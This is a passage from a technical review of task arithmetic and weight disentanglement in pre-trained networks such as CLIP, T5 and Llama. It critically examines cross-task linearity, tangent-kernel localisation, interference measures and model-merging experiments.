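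Under this property, task arithmetic corresponds to operations on features. The weights θ0 + α(τi + τj) lie halfway between θ0 + 2ατi and θ0 + 2ατj, so the merged network's features should be roughly the average of the features of two networks, each with one task vector added at twice the coefficient. Likewise, θ0 lies halfway between θ0 + ατ and θ0 − ατ, so subtracting a task vector should change the features by roughly the opposite of what adding it does. This symmetry is exact for f_lin, but here it holds only to the extent that the curvature is small.

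### Additivity without localisation

Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that weight disentanglement is roughly a consequence of cross-task linearity. Their theorem starts from an identity. For k tasks, the merged weights θ0 + Σi αiτi are the plain average of k + 1 sets of weights: θ0 itself and, for each task, θ0 + (k + 1)αiτi. If averaging weights averages outputs, then

f(x; θ0 + Σi αiτi) ≈ Σi gi(x) + g0(x)

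where

gi(x) = f(x; θ0 + (k + 1)αiτi) / (k + 1)

g0(x) = f(x; θ0) / (k + 1)

This has the same form as the sum that defines weight disentanglement, with one function for each task vector and one for the pre-trained network.

The derivation needs two assumptions that go beyond the experiments on pairs of networks. One is that cross-task linearity holds between networks that each contain k + 1 times a scaled task vector. For k = 8 tasks at α = 0.3, each network would contain 2.7 times a full task vector, while the networks in Zhou and colleagues' main tests of task arithmetic contained 0.4 times a full vector.

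Cross-task linearity must also be transitive, meaning that if it holds between networks A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. Zhou and colleagues state this as a conjecture, based on the pairs they examined. It is not true of functions in general. The function uv(1 − u − v) is zero along all three sides of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is linear between any two corners. At the centre, however, it equals 1/27 instead of zero. Linearity between every pair of specialists therefore need not extend to a mixture of three.

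Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem does not imply weight disentanglement. The definition requires each gi to be zero outside its own task's support. In the theorem, if τi comes from fine-tuning on traffic signs and x is a satellite photograph, gi(x) is a fraction of the traffic-sign network's output for that photograph, which need not be zero. The definition also requires g0 to be zero inside every support, but in the theorem it is a fraction of the pre-trained network's output everywhere.

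Rewriting the sum does not remove the problem. Collecting the pre-trained terms gives

f(x; θ0 + Σi αiτi) ≈ f(x; θ0) + Σi [ f(x; θ0 + (k + 1)αiτi) − f(x; θ0) ] / (k + 1)

Each bracket is now the change that one task vector makes. Weight disentanglement requires the bracket for traffic signs to be zero on satellite photographs, but cross-task linearity does not guarantee this.

A network can be exactly linear in its weights and still lack weight disentanglement, as an example with a single weight shows. Let f(x) = wx, with w = 1 after pre-training. Suppose the task vector for a task on positive inputs raises w by 1, and the task vector for a task on negative inputs lowers it by 1. Because the network is linear in w, cross-task linearity holds exactly, and so does the original hypothesis of a linear regime. But adding both vectors with the same coefficient returns the pre-trained network, which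 has neither of the skills learned in fine-tuning.

Zhou and colleagues call weight disentanglement "too idealistic" to hold in practice and present cross-task linearity as a relaxed version of it. Exact disentanglement is unrealistic, but a relaxed version would still require each vector's effects outside its task to be small, whereas cross-task linearity sets no limit on them.

Their own experiments supply some of what the theorem lacks. In one, they averaged the features of two edited ViT-B/32 networks partway through the encoder and passed the result to the remaining layers of the pre-trained network. This hybrid did well on both tasks, while using the features of either edited network alone did well only on that network's task. In another, they subtracted a task vector's effect on the features of ViT-L/14, which sharply lowered accuracy on that task but barely changed accuracy on the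 control task. In both experiments, the tasks interfered little in feature space, which does not follow from linearity.

Additivity could still help two skills survive without strict localisation. Suppose that, on a photograph of a stop sign, one network scores "stop" 10 points above any other class, while a network edited for satellite images scores it 2 points below the leading class, "yield". Averaging their outputs still leaves "stop" 4 points above "yield". Wortsman and colleagues found a similar effect when averaging the outputs of CLIP with and without a classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet. The fine-tuned version was more confident on ImageNet and the pre-trained one on less typical images, so the average tended to follow whichever was more accurate. If specialists for different tasks behave the same way, a merged network can keep the right labels despite considerable interference in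 its outputs. Linearity explains the averaging, but not why the satellite vector disturbs the scores for a stop sign so much less than the traffic-sign vector improves them.

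## How separate task functions appear in the tangent kernel

The condition that Liu and colleagues derive for two tasks, τ2 · ∇f(x; θ0) = 0 on task 1's images, extends to any number of tasks. In the linearised model, the other tasks' vectors change the output on an image x from task t by

Σj≠t αj τj · ∇f(x; θ0)

This interference is zero for every choice of coefficients exactly when

τj · ∇f(x; θ0) = 0 for every x in Dt and every j ≠ t

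Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, had already derived the two-task version, and *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* contains the general version, called function localization. A classifier has one gradient per class score, so the condition must hold separately for each of the 43 traffic-sign scores. Every task vector must satisfy the condition on inputs outside all the tasks.

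The condition has to hold for every choice of coefficients. With fixed coefficients, only the sum would have to be zero, so one vector could raise the score for "stop" while another lowered it by the same amount. Removing or rescaling either vector would then break the cancellation.

### Two weights and two tasks

Consider a linearised model with one output and two weights. Suppose its gradient is (1, 0.1) at every input of task 1 and (0.1, 1) at every input of task 2, so each task depends mostly on one weight and slightly on the other. A gradient step of size 1 that raises the output gives τ1 = (1, 0.1) for task 1 and τ2 = (0.1, 1) for task 2. On task 1, the two vectors change the output by

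τ1 · (1, 0.1) = 1 + 0.01 = 1.01

τ2 · (1, 0.1) = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

The second task's vector therefore affects task 1 about a fifth as much as the first task's own vector does. These two numbers are also values of the neural tangent kernel, which is 1.01 between two inputs of the same task and 0.2 between inputs of different tasks. More training on task 2 would not remove the interference. A linearised model's gradients are fixed, so further steps change the length of τ2 but not its direction.

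Other choices of task vector give different results in the same model.

| Task vectors | τ1 · τ2 | Effect of τ1 on task 1 | Effect of τ2 on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step each: (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) | 0.2 | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| Orthogonal: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| No interference: (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.99 | 0 |

The vectors in the second row could come from fine-tuning only the first weight on task 1 and only the second on task 2. They are orthogonal and share no weights, but τ2 still changes task 1's output by 0.1 because that output depends slightly on the second weight. In the third row, τ2 also lowers the first weight just enough to cancel this effect, which removes the interference but means the vectors are no longer orthogonal.

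Orthogonality between task vectors is therefore related to interference, but it is the wrong thing to check. Yoshida and colleagues point out that if τ2 comes from a single gradient step, it is a combination of the gradients at task 2's inputs. The product τ1 · τ2 is then a sum of the interference terms τ1 · ∇f(x; θ0), each weighted by the slope of the loss, so large terms of opposite sign can cancel. Across pairs of the eight benchmark tasks, they found only a weak correlation between the cosine similarity of two task vectors and the size of the interference terms.

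Real tasks have many images with different gradients, so we compare the subspaces that the two tasks' gradients span. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, for networks that lose earlier skills as they learn new tasks. They define forgetting as the squared change in the outputs on the old task's inputs, which in the linear regime is the interference term squared and summed. It depends on the angles between the old task's subspace and the new task's. In the two-weight model, each subspace is a line, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2/1.01, or about 0.2.

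In their formula, the overlap is multiplied by the model's remaining errors on the new task. If there are none, the model has nothing to learn and forgets nothing, however large the overlap. In task arithmetic, if the pre-trained network already fits task 2 perfectly, τ2 is zero and cannot disturb task 1, but τ1 can still change the outputs on task 2's inputs.

### Kernel eigenfunctions

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues studied the question using the kernel's eigenfunctions rather than particular task vectors. For a finite set of n images, the kernel values form an n × n matrix K. If r lists the model's output errors on these images, one gradient step on a squared-error loss changes the outputs by ηKr, where η is the step size. Correcting the output on one image generally changes the outputs on others too. An eigenvector v is a pattern of values over the images for which Kv = λv. If the errors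 follow this pattern, the step changes the outputs by ηλ times those errors.

Eigenfunctions φρ(x) extend these patterns from a finite list of images to all inputs in the tasks. Together with their eigenvalues λρ, they make up the whole kernel:

k(x, x′) = Σρ λρ φρ(x) φρ(x′)

The functions that the kernel can learn are sums Σρ cρφρ(x) for which Σρ cρ²/λρ is finite. The smaller the eigenvalue λρ, the more a given coefficient cρ adds to the second sum. Eigenfunctions with an eigenvalue of zero cannot be used.

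An eigenfunction is localised on a task if it is zero at every input of the other tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues show that localised eigenfunctions are sufficient for task arithmetic. Suppose each task's function, the change its vector makes to the output, is a linear combination of eigenfunctions localised on that task. At an input of task 1, the other tasks' functions are zero because all their eigenfunctions are zero, so the sum of all the task functions equals task 1's function. The same argument works for every other task and for any coefficients on the task vectors.

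Eigenfunctions are fully localised exactly when the kernel is zero between tasks. If every eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue is localised on a single task, then for two images from different tasks each term in the sum for k(x, x′) has a factor of zero, so the kernel between them is zero. Conversely, if the kernel is zero between tasks, K splits into separate blocks, and one can choose eigenvectors that each lie within a single block. In a network with this property, linearised fine-tuning on one task cannot affect another, whatever the labels are.

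The two-weight model shows that tasks can be perfectly separate without localised eigenfunctions. With one input per task, its kernel matrix has 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.21, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.81. Both are spread equally over the two tasks, but their difference is zero on task 1 and non-zero on task 2. The vector τ2 = (−0.1, 1) in the last row of the table produces a function of this kind.

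Training on task 2 alone moves the weights only along task 2's gradient, so it does not reach that vector. Reaching it requires some information about task 1's gradients, which some fine-tuning methods supply by penalizing the interference terms.

The cancellation works because each eigenvector is a single number on task 1, so the two are indistinguishable there. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' second result rules this out by assuming that the eigenfunctions that are nonzero on at least one of a task's inputs are linearly independent on those inputs, meaning that no combination of them is zero on all the inputs unless all its coefficients are zero. Under this assumption, task arithmetic requires localised eigenfunctions.

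With two tasks, task arithmetic requires task 2's function to be zero on task 1's inputs. That function is a combination of eigenfunctions, and by independence, any eigenfunction that is not zero on all of task 1's inputs must have a coefficient of zero. Task 2 therefore uses only eigenfunctions that are zero on those inputs. With more tasks, the other tasks' functions might cancel one another there for some choices of task coefficients, but not for all.

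### The Fourier example

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues apply the second result to inputs spread evenly around a ring. The kernel of a very wide, untrained, fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenfunctions are the sines and cosines of a Fourier series. If one task covers the upper half of the ring and another the lower half, a sine wave learned on the upper half continues around the lower half, because no sine or cosine is zero along a whole arc. Sines and cosines of different frequencies are also linearly independent on any arc. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that these networks cannot perform task arithmetic in this setting, and they extend the argument to untrained convolutional networks.

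This conclusion holds for functions made of finitely many frequencies, but not for all infinite sums. A smooth bump that is zero outside the upper half of the ring has a Fourier series with infinitely many waves, which cancel exactly on the lower half. Linear independence in the usual sense concerns only finite combinations, so it does not rule this out. A kernel whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough with frequency, as they do for common network types, can represent such bumps.

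In this example, fine-tuning on inputs from the upper half produces a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on those inputs. These functions extend into the lower half, so the output changes there too unless the weights make them cancel. Separate functions for the two tasks exist, but training can still fail to learn them because the kernel is non-zero between the tasks.

### The local-energy experiment

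To find out whether CLIP has localised eigenfunctions, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed kernel values for the pre-trained ViT-B/32 encoder on 200 random training images from each of two datasets, RESISC45 (aerial scenes) and Cars. They treated RESISC45 as the task being learned and Cars as a control. Their 200 × 400 matrix has a row for each RESISC45 image and a column for each image from either dataset.

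A matrix that is not square has no eigenvectors. The team therefore used its singular value decomposition, which gives up to 200 patterns of values over the 400 images, and took these as estimates of the eigenfunctions. They then computed what they call the local energy of each image,

Eloc(x) = Σρ φρ(x)²

which adds up the squared values of all the patterns at that image. The local energy was much higher on the RESISC45 images than on the Cars images, and three further pairs of datasets gave similar plots. In a randomly initialised encoder the localisation was "non-trivial but considerably poor", which fits the failure of task arithmetic in networks that start from random weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take the plots to confirm that CLIP has localised eigenfunctions and that task arithmetic works because the network uses them.

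The plots do not establish this, because leaving out the control task's rows changes what the calculation measures. In the two-weight model, both eigenvectors of the full kernel matrix are spread equally over the tasks. Keeping only task 1's row leaves the matrix (1.01, 0.2), whose single pattern is that row scaled to length 1, or about (0.98, 0.19). Squaring its entries gives a local energy of 0.96 on task 1 and 0.04 on task 2, which indicates strong localisation even though neither eigenvector of the full matrix is localised.

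Using the full matrix with the same formula would not help either, because every image would then have the same local energy in every network. The eigenvectors of a 400 × 400 kernel matrix form a complete set of perpendicular directions, and the squares of their values at any one image always add up to 1.

The row-only calculation captures the set of functions that linearised fine-tuning can learn from the RESISC45 images. Each function is a weighted sum of the matrix's rows, and the singular patterns are a basis for these sums. High energy on RESISC45 and low energy on Cars therefore reflect, at least partly, how little the kernel overlaps between the two datasets.

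For task arithmetic, overlap matters more than the shape of the eigenvectors. If the off-diagonal value in the two-weight model were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the interference after one gradient step would be negligible, but the eigenvectors would still be (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, spread equally over both tasks because the two diagonal values are equal. A network can therefore be nearly free of interference without having localised eigenfunctions.

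Local energy is a poor measure of overlap too, because it counts all the patterns equally. For example, suppose every image has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.5 with every other image, regardless of dataset. A gradient step to raise the output on all 200 aerial images together would raise it by 100.5 on each of them and by 100 on each car photograph, so interference would be almost total. Yet the local energy would be 0.9975 on the aerial images and 0.0025 on the cars.

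The reason is that 199 of the 200 patterns only distinguish aerial images from each other and are zero on all the cars. The remaining pattern, which covers both datasets almost evenly, accounts for nearly all the change in that gradient step but only a two-hundredth of the total energy. Aerial images not among the 200 would score just as low as the cars.

This problem arises if the same RESISC45 images supply both the rows and half of the columns, as the appendix's description of the sampling suggests. The random encoder's poor result shows that this overlap doesn't guarantee a high score, but the pre-trained encoder could score higher because its gradients distinguish individual images better, not because they separate tasks. Measuring local energy on fresh RESISC45 images would help settle this. If the plot reflects task separation, those images should score well above the car images.

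Another limitation is that the team computed a separate matrix for each class score to save memory, so each matrix compares gradients of only one score at different images. Fine-tuning on RESISC45 adjusts the scores for aerial scenes, while any harm to performance on Cars would appear in the scores for car models. A full test would need the kernel values between scene scores and car scores.

Aerial scenes and photographs of cars also look very different, so low overlap between them is unsurprising. EuroSAT would be a harder control for RESISC45, since both contain overhead images.

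### Measuring the interference terms

Yoshida and colleagues avoid these difficulties by measuring the interference terms themselves. For tasks A and B, they define the τ-Jacobian product as

τJp = ½ ( ‖τA · ∇f(xB; θ0)‖² + ‖τB · ∇f(xA; θ0)‖² )

averaged over the images of each task. The double bars combine the changes in all the outputs into one length. This is essentially the representation drift that Porrello and colleagues use, taken in both directions with a coefficient of 1. Unlike local energy, it depends on the task vectors that training actually produced.

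Linearised versions of the CLIP encoders were trained on the eight benchmark tasks. For ViT-B/32, τJp was 4.1 for Cars and MNIST, 6.6 for textures and traffic signs, and 10.1 for EuroSAT and RESISC45, so the most similar-looking of these pairs interfered most. Pairs with higher τJp also had smaller areas of low disentanglement error on the heatmaps. Over all 28 pairs, τJp correlated with the merged network's normalised accuracy at −0.80 for ViT-B/32, −0.84 for ViT-B/16 and −0.61 for ViT-L/14.

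These correlations are good evidence that the interference terms matter in practice, but they may overstate how well τJp predicts the outcome for ordinary linearised vectors. The plots also include vectors that Yoshida and colleagues trained specifically to have a low τJp. If the coefficients were computed over both groups, part of the correlation comes from the difference between the groups.

The same experiments show that linearised CLIP models are far from satisfying the condition exactly. If each task vector minimises its own task's loss and doesn't affect the other tasks, the best coefficient for adding the vectors in a linearised model is α = 1. But when all eight linearised vectors were added at α = 1, ViT-B/32 classified only 55.4% of images correctly, compared with 74.3% at the best common coefficient. For ViT-L/14, the figures were 80.5% and 85.8%. So even if CLIP's kernel separates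 tasks to some degree, the separation is too weak for eight full task vectors to be added without a considerable drop in accuracy.

Interference may be weaker in some language models. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* compares each specialist's accuracy on the other specialists' tasks with that of the pre-trained network. T5-Small, a text model, largely kept its pre-trained accuracy on those tasks under every fine-tuning method tested, while the existing methods caused more interference in ViT-B/32.

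All of this concerns linearised models, but ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP leaves the linear regime. In the actual network, adding τ1 changes the gradients that determine τ2's effect, so a condition on the gradients at θ0 cannot rule out interference. Suppose a network outputs (1 + a + ab)x on task 1's inputs, with a = b = 0 after pre-training, and that τ1 raises a by 1 and τ2 raises b by 1. At the pre-trained weights, the output's gradient with respect to b is zero, so τ2 · ∇f(x; θ0) = 0 and the linearised model has no interference on task 1. But the actual network outputs 2x with τ1 alone and 3x with both vectors. Preventing this would require τ2 to be orthogonal to the gradients at every point between θ0 + α1τ1 and θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2, and neither the local-energy plots nor τJp tests for that.

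## Evidence that pre-training produces the property

Weight disentanglement could come from the pre-trained weights or, as Liu and colleagues point out, from the way fine-tuning constructs the task vectors. One way to separate these possibilities is to keep the fine-tuning recipe but start from random weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did this in 2023 with the same three vision transformers and eight tasks. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

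| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one task at a time | 48.5 | 40.6 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all eight vectors added | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Linearised fine-tuning, one task at a time | 27.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| Linearised fine-tuning, all eight vectors added | 3.8 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

Guessing would score about 4.7% on this mix of tasks, so the merged networks perform at chance. Some score slightly below the untrained network, but a one-point difference means little this close to chance.

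In ViT-B/32, the smallest network, fine-tuning from random weights raised average accuracy by 43 points. This was about as much as fine-tuning from CLIP's weights, which raised it from 48.4% to roughly 93%. Adding the eight task vectors preserved about half of the gain in CLIP but almost none of it in the randomly initialized network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that networks acquire the capacity for task arithmetic during pre-training.

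### Other differences between random and pre-trained networks

The random networks learned their tasks less well, which might explain the failure. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reply that the two base-size encoders, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, were able to learn the tasks because they reached moderate accuracy on most of them. This answer is fair for those two encoders but weaker for ViT-L/14, whose specialists averaged only 18.0%. They attribute the low accuracy to overfitting, although 2,000 small steps may also be too few to train a network of that size from scratch.

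Low accuracy after merging does not prove interference, because merging shrinks each update as well as combining it with others. CLIP classifies about half of the images correctly before fine-tuning, so adding 30% of a task vector may be enough to correct many of the rest. A randomly initialized network lacks this initial accuracy, so 30% of its task vector might be nearly useless even with no other vector present.

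The disentanglement error avoids this problem. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mapped it for several pairs of tasks in the randomly initialised ViT-B/32 and found high error for every pair. These maps are better evidence than the accuracies, but some of the extra error may come from near-ties between classes rather than from stronger interference. A specialist that is right only half the time probably has many near-ties, and even a small disturbance can change the label in those cases.

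The random networks probably also moved further from their starting weights. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With the schedule used here, no weight can move much more than 0.01 from either starting point. A pre-trained network probably stays well below this limit, because it has less to learn and successive steps partly cancel. The non-linear part of the change matters more in larger updates, and it seems to cause some of the interference.

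Work on pre-trained networks confirms that the length of task vectors can determine whether merging succeeds. *DisTaC* (2025) reports that one unusually long task vector worsened every merging method tested, by up to 14%. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) describes a case where task addition fails because the vectors are long. No study appears to have compared random and pre-trained starting weights using updates of the same length, so it is unknown how much length affected the 2023 experiment.

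However, the linearised results in the table limit how much the length of the task vectors could explain. In a linearised model, lengthening all the vectors by the same factor does not change the balance between each vector's effects on its own task and on the others, and a smaller α completely undoes the lengthening. Yet the linearised random networks also fell to chance when the vectors were added, so long updates in general could not have caused this failure. Unequal lengths could still have let one task dominate the others. Overlap between the tasks in the random network's kernel is a more likely cause, and it fits the poor localisation that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found there.

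Random and pre-trained weights also differ in simpler ways, such as the typical size of the weights in each layer. Shuffling the pre-trained weights within each layer would keep those sizes but destroy what the network had learned. If task arithmetic also failed when starting from the shuffled weights, the case that it depends on learned structure would be stronger.

### Varying the amount of pre-training

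Showing how the property develops requires testing intermediate amounts of pre-training. Zhou and colleagues came closest to doing this, although they measured cross-task linearity, which is how closely the features of a network made by averaging two networks' weights match the average of those two networks' features. They pre-trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional image network, on five classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Pre-training lasted between 0 and 20 epochs, or passes over the data. They then fine-tuned copies of the network on other groups of five classes for 10 epochs.

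With more pre-training, the features of the averaged network became closer in direction and length to the average of the specialists' features. The amount of fine-tuning mattered less. When Zhou and colleagues fixed pre-training at 10 epochs and varied fine-tuning from 0 to 20, a slight mismatch in direction appeared with any fine-tuning, and the lengths showed no clear trend.

Further experiments varied how similar the tasks were, using groups of ImageNet classes. One replaced a growing share of the images in both fine-tuning tasks with images from the pre-training task, and cross-task linearity improved. Another replaced images from one fine-tuning task with images from the other, and cross-task linearity barely changed.

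The second experiment shows that cross-task linearity does not measure weight disentanglement. When all the images have been replaced, the two fine-tuning tasks are identical, so their task vectors should have much the same effect. Adding the second will then change the output on the first task's images about as much as adding the first did. The task vectors cannot have separate, localised effects in that case, yet cross-task linearity hardly changes as the tasks become more alike.

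Shorter updates might also explain the other results. Zhou and colleagues' bound on the error grows with the squared distance between the two fine-tuned networks. Mixing in pre-training images leaves less to learn in fine-tuning, and longer pre-training may do the same, so in both cases the fine-tuned networks may have ended up closer together. The experiments therefore support the claim that pre-training makes merging more predictable, but they do not show that pre-training separates the tasks.

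A more direct test would be to fine-tune each saved checkpoint from a single pre-training run on the same tasks and measure how the disentanglement error changes from one checkpoint to the next. Hazimeh and colleagues suggested small controlled experiments of this general kind in 2024. No such measurements appear to exist for language models, although developers have released intermediate checkpoints of several.

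The closest work on language models is *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which merged checkpoints from within a pre-training run. Merging checkpoints from a stable phase of training improved performance and predicted the effect of annealing, in which developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training. But the checkpoints were successive stages of one model in general training, not models specialised for different tasks, so merging them successfully is not evidence that the model keeps tasks separate.

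### Kinds of pre-training

Weight disentanglement might have depended on CLIP's training on captions. Hazimeh and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 encoders from CLIP and three other kinds of pre-training. Supervised networks learn to predict image labels, a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, and DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image.

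The heatmaps for all four networks show an area of low disentanglement error around the pre-trained weights. This area is largest for CLIP, followed by the supervised network, and is smaller for MAE and DINO. Hazimeh and colleagues conclude that weight disentanglement is a general consequence of pre-training and doesn't require language.

That conclusion is plausible, but the maps alone support it only modestly. Only the size of a low-error area is informative, and the axes measure it in units of each network's own task vectors. Hazimeh and colleagues searched for a suitable fine-tuning learning rate for each network, so some networks may have had longer vectors than others. If a network's vectors were twice as long, its low-error area would look half as wide, even if it tolerated the same changes in its weights.

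Accuracy is even harder to interpret in this study. Networks without a text encoder cannot build a classification layer from captions, so Hazimeh and colleagues first trained a new layer for each task with the encoder frozen (linear probing). They then froze that layer and fine-tuned the encoder. They trained layers for CLIP too, to make the comparison direct. They tested the merged encoder on each task with that task's layer.

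In the table, "IN1k" and "IN21k" are versions of ImageNet with about 1 million and 14 million images. LAION-400M and LAION-2B contain roughly 400 million and 2 billion captioned images. "Share of gain kept" is the part of the improvement from fine-tuning the encoder that remained after merging, calculated from the three columns before it. All figures except α are percentages.

| Encoder and pre-training | Probing only | Merged | Specialists | Share of gain kept | Normalised accuracy | Best α |
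|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, supervised, IN1k | 72.1 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 9 | 82.0 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised, IN21k | 80.7 | 81.7 | 91.7 | 9 | 89.3 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE, IN1k | 62.8 | 63.1 | 84.5 | 1 | 73.0 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO, IN1k | 82.2 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 0 | 90.9 | 0.00 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP, LAION-400M | 86.3 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 53 | 94.9 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP, LAION-2B | 86.0 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 55 | 94.5 | 0.15 |
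| ViT-L, supervised, IN21k | 80.3 | 83.4 | 92.2 | 26 | 90.8 | 0.05 |
| ViT-L, CLIP, LAION-2B | 90.8 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 36 | 96.7 | 0.15 |

Normalised accuracy for the base-size encoders ranges from 73.0% to 94.9%, but these figures overstate the success of task addition because most of the accuracy comes from the trained layers. DINO's 90.9% comes entirely from those layers. The base-size supervised and MAE encoders gained at most 1.7 points from task addition. Only CLIP kept a large share of what its specialists had learned.

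CLIP keeps a similar share of the gain on the ordinary benchmark, where captions supply the classification layer. There, the same LAION-2B encoder started at 54.4%, its specialists reached 91.4% and the merged network reached 72.4%, so merging kept about 49% of the gain. Normalised accuracy is very different in the two set-ups, at 77.2% on the ordinary benchmark and 94.5% on the other, though the ability to combine updates seems to be much the same.

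DINO's best coefficient of zero may be slightly too low, because Hazimeh and colleagues tried coefficients in steps of 0.05, and a value such as 0.02 might have helped a little. The low best coefficients of the other encoders might reflect long task vectors as well as interference.

Three of the encoders had the same architecture and pre-training images, so they are the fairest comparison of training methods. Judged by linear probing, DINO had the best features (82.2%), followed by the supervised encoder (72.1%) and MAE (62.8%). Yet adding task vectors helped the supervised encoder most and DINO not at all. Features that separate classes well are therefore not enough to make task vectors combine well.

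The comparison is weaker evidence about why CLIP did best, because CLIP differs from the others in both training method and amount of data. Within each method, more data made little difference. The supervised encoders kept the same share of their gains when trained on 1 million images as on 14 million, and their heatmaps looked almost alike. CLIP did no better with 2 billion captioned images than with 400 million.

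### Linear probing as a baseline

Probing is also a practical alternative to task arithmetic. The CLIP encoder trained on LAION-2B reached 86.0% with trained layers and no task vectors, 13.6 points more than task addition achieved with caption layers. Someone with labelled data for a fixed list of tasks can train a small layer for each and leave the encoder unchanged, but they lose the ability to classify images into new categories by writing captions for them. Hazimeh and colleagues recommend probing for users who don't need that ability, because it takes little compute.

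Training the layer and the encoder together produced a different ranking. When the layer was randomly initialized, the supervised IN21k encoder scored highest in the base-size group after task addition, at 55.5%. CLIP scored 45.8% and 47.0% with its two datasets, the supervised IN1k encoder 44.5%, DINO 27.9% and MAE 25.3%. The best coefficients were between 0.25 and 0.35, so the task vectors contributed to these scores.

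Interference is not the only problem that lowers these accuracies. A layer trained alongside the encoder is fitted to the fully fine-tuned features, but the merged encoder contains only about 30% of each update. When Hazimeh and colleagues trained CLIP's encoder and layer together but initialized the layer from captions, task addition reached 71.2%, almost as high as with a frozen caption layer. Most of CLIP's drop in accuracy therefore came from starting with a random layer. A ranking based on randomly initialized layers may reflect how far each encoder moved to suit its new layer more than how well its pre-trained weights separate tasks.

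With jointly trained layers, all the encoders except MAE kept high normalised accuracy for two or three tasks but lost accuracy as more were added. Two-task heatmaps cannot show this decline.

### Size, architecture and language

Larger networks seem to be more disentangled. Hazimeh and colleagues found clearly lower disentanglement error in a supervised ViT-L than in a ViT-B trained on the same images, which agrees with the earlier maps for CLIP. In their table, the larger supervised encoder also kept more of its gains than the smaller one, 26% against 9%. For CLIP, the large encoder kept less than the base one, 36% against 55%. But probing had already brought the large CLIP encoder to within five points of its specialists, so its 36% is a share of a small difference.

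The property isn't confined to transformers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated task addition with a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, trained with CLIP on LAION-400M. Average accuracy rose from 57.5% to 79.1%, with a normalised accuracy of 83.6%. Their experiment on a supervised ViT-B/16 with jointly trained layers reached 54.9%.

The evidence for text is a map of T5-Base's disentanglement error on one pair of tasks, judging whether film reviews are positive and answering science questions. The map has a clear area of low error around the pre-trained weights. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the two tasks have very different inputs and T5-Base is small by current standards.

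The ConvNeXt and T5 results show that weight disentanglement occurs in other pre-trained networks, but not that pre-training caused it, because the accuracy comparison with random weights covers only vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues tested a convolutional network from random weights, a ResNet-18 with zero epochs of pre-training, but only for cross-task linearity.

### What the network already half knows

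Another way to study pre-training is to keep the pre-trained network fixed and test which updates to it still work after being merged. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did this with LoRA updates to language models. They repeatedly merged each update with randomly chosen others and defined its mergeability as its average success on its own task after merging.

In the first experiment, each update was meant to teach the model a single fact. Llama-3.2-3B answered 1,931 questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, places and other entities. Each question had eight possible answers, and the model got 1,107 right. For each of the other 824, a separate copy of the model was fine-tuned on the Wikipedia page about the entity, which corrected the answer in 639 cases. These 639 updates were then merged in groups of about 50.

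Updates survived merging best when the model had nearly answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Mergeability was higher when the original gap between the probabilities of the chosen and correct answers was smaller. However, updates that survived every merge had a worse average starting rank for the correct answer than this trend would predict. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-3B, a model from another developer.

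The second experiment used 81 existing updates for Mistral-7B, each of which solved its own language task with at least 99% accuracy. After merging, accuracy was higher on tasks where the original model had done better.

Update length explained little of the variation in mergeability. In the PopQA experiment, the correlation between the two was only 0.10. Mistral updates in the lowest fifth of the mergeability scale had an average length of 1.15, while the averages for the other groups ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. So unusually long updates merged badly, but length did not distinguish the other groups from one another.

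Rahamim and colleagues argue that what a model learned in pre-training is a major cause of mergeability. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that averaging is more predictable when the fine-tuning data is similar to the pre-training data. But the mergeability measure differs from disentanglement in ways that could produce the same pattern even if tasks were no better separated.

In the Mistral experiment, mergeability is the merged model's accuracy, which includes whatever the original model could already do. If merging cancelled all the updates, each task's mergeability would equal the original model's accuracy on that task. The two would correlate perfectly, even though the merged model kept none of the updates.

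The PopQA experiment avoids this because the original model answered every question wrong, but how far the correct answer initially trails the leading one still affects the result. If it starts just behind, a small part of an update is enough to put it ahead. If it starts further behind, it needs more of the update, and the model may revert to the wrong answer once merging dilutes that update. Rahamim and colleagues also found that fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer most for the updates that merged best, which would have given those answers a larger lead for merging to erase.

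They report that highly mergeable updates did equally well whichever group they were merged with, and infer that mergeability is mainly a property of the update itself. A wide margin would explain this result too. Weight disentanglement also depends on how little an update disturbs other tasks, which the score on its own task does not measure.

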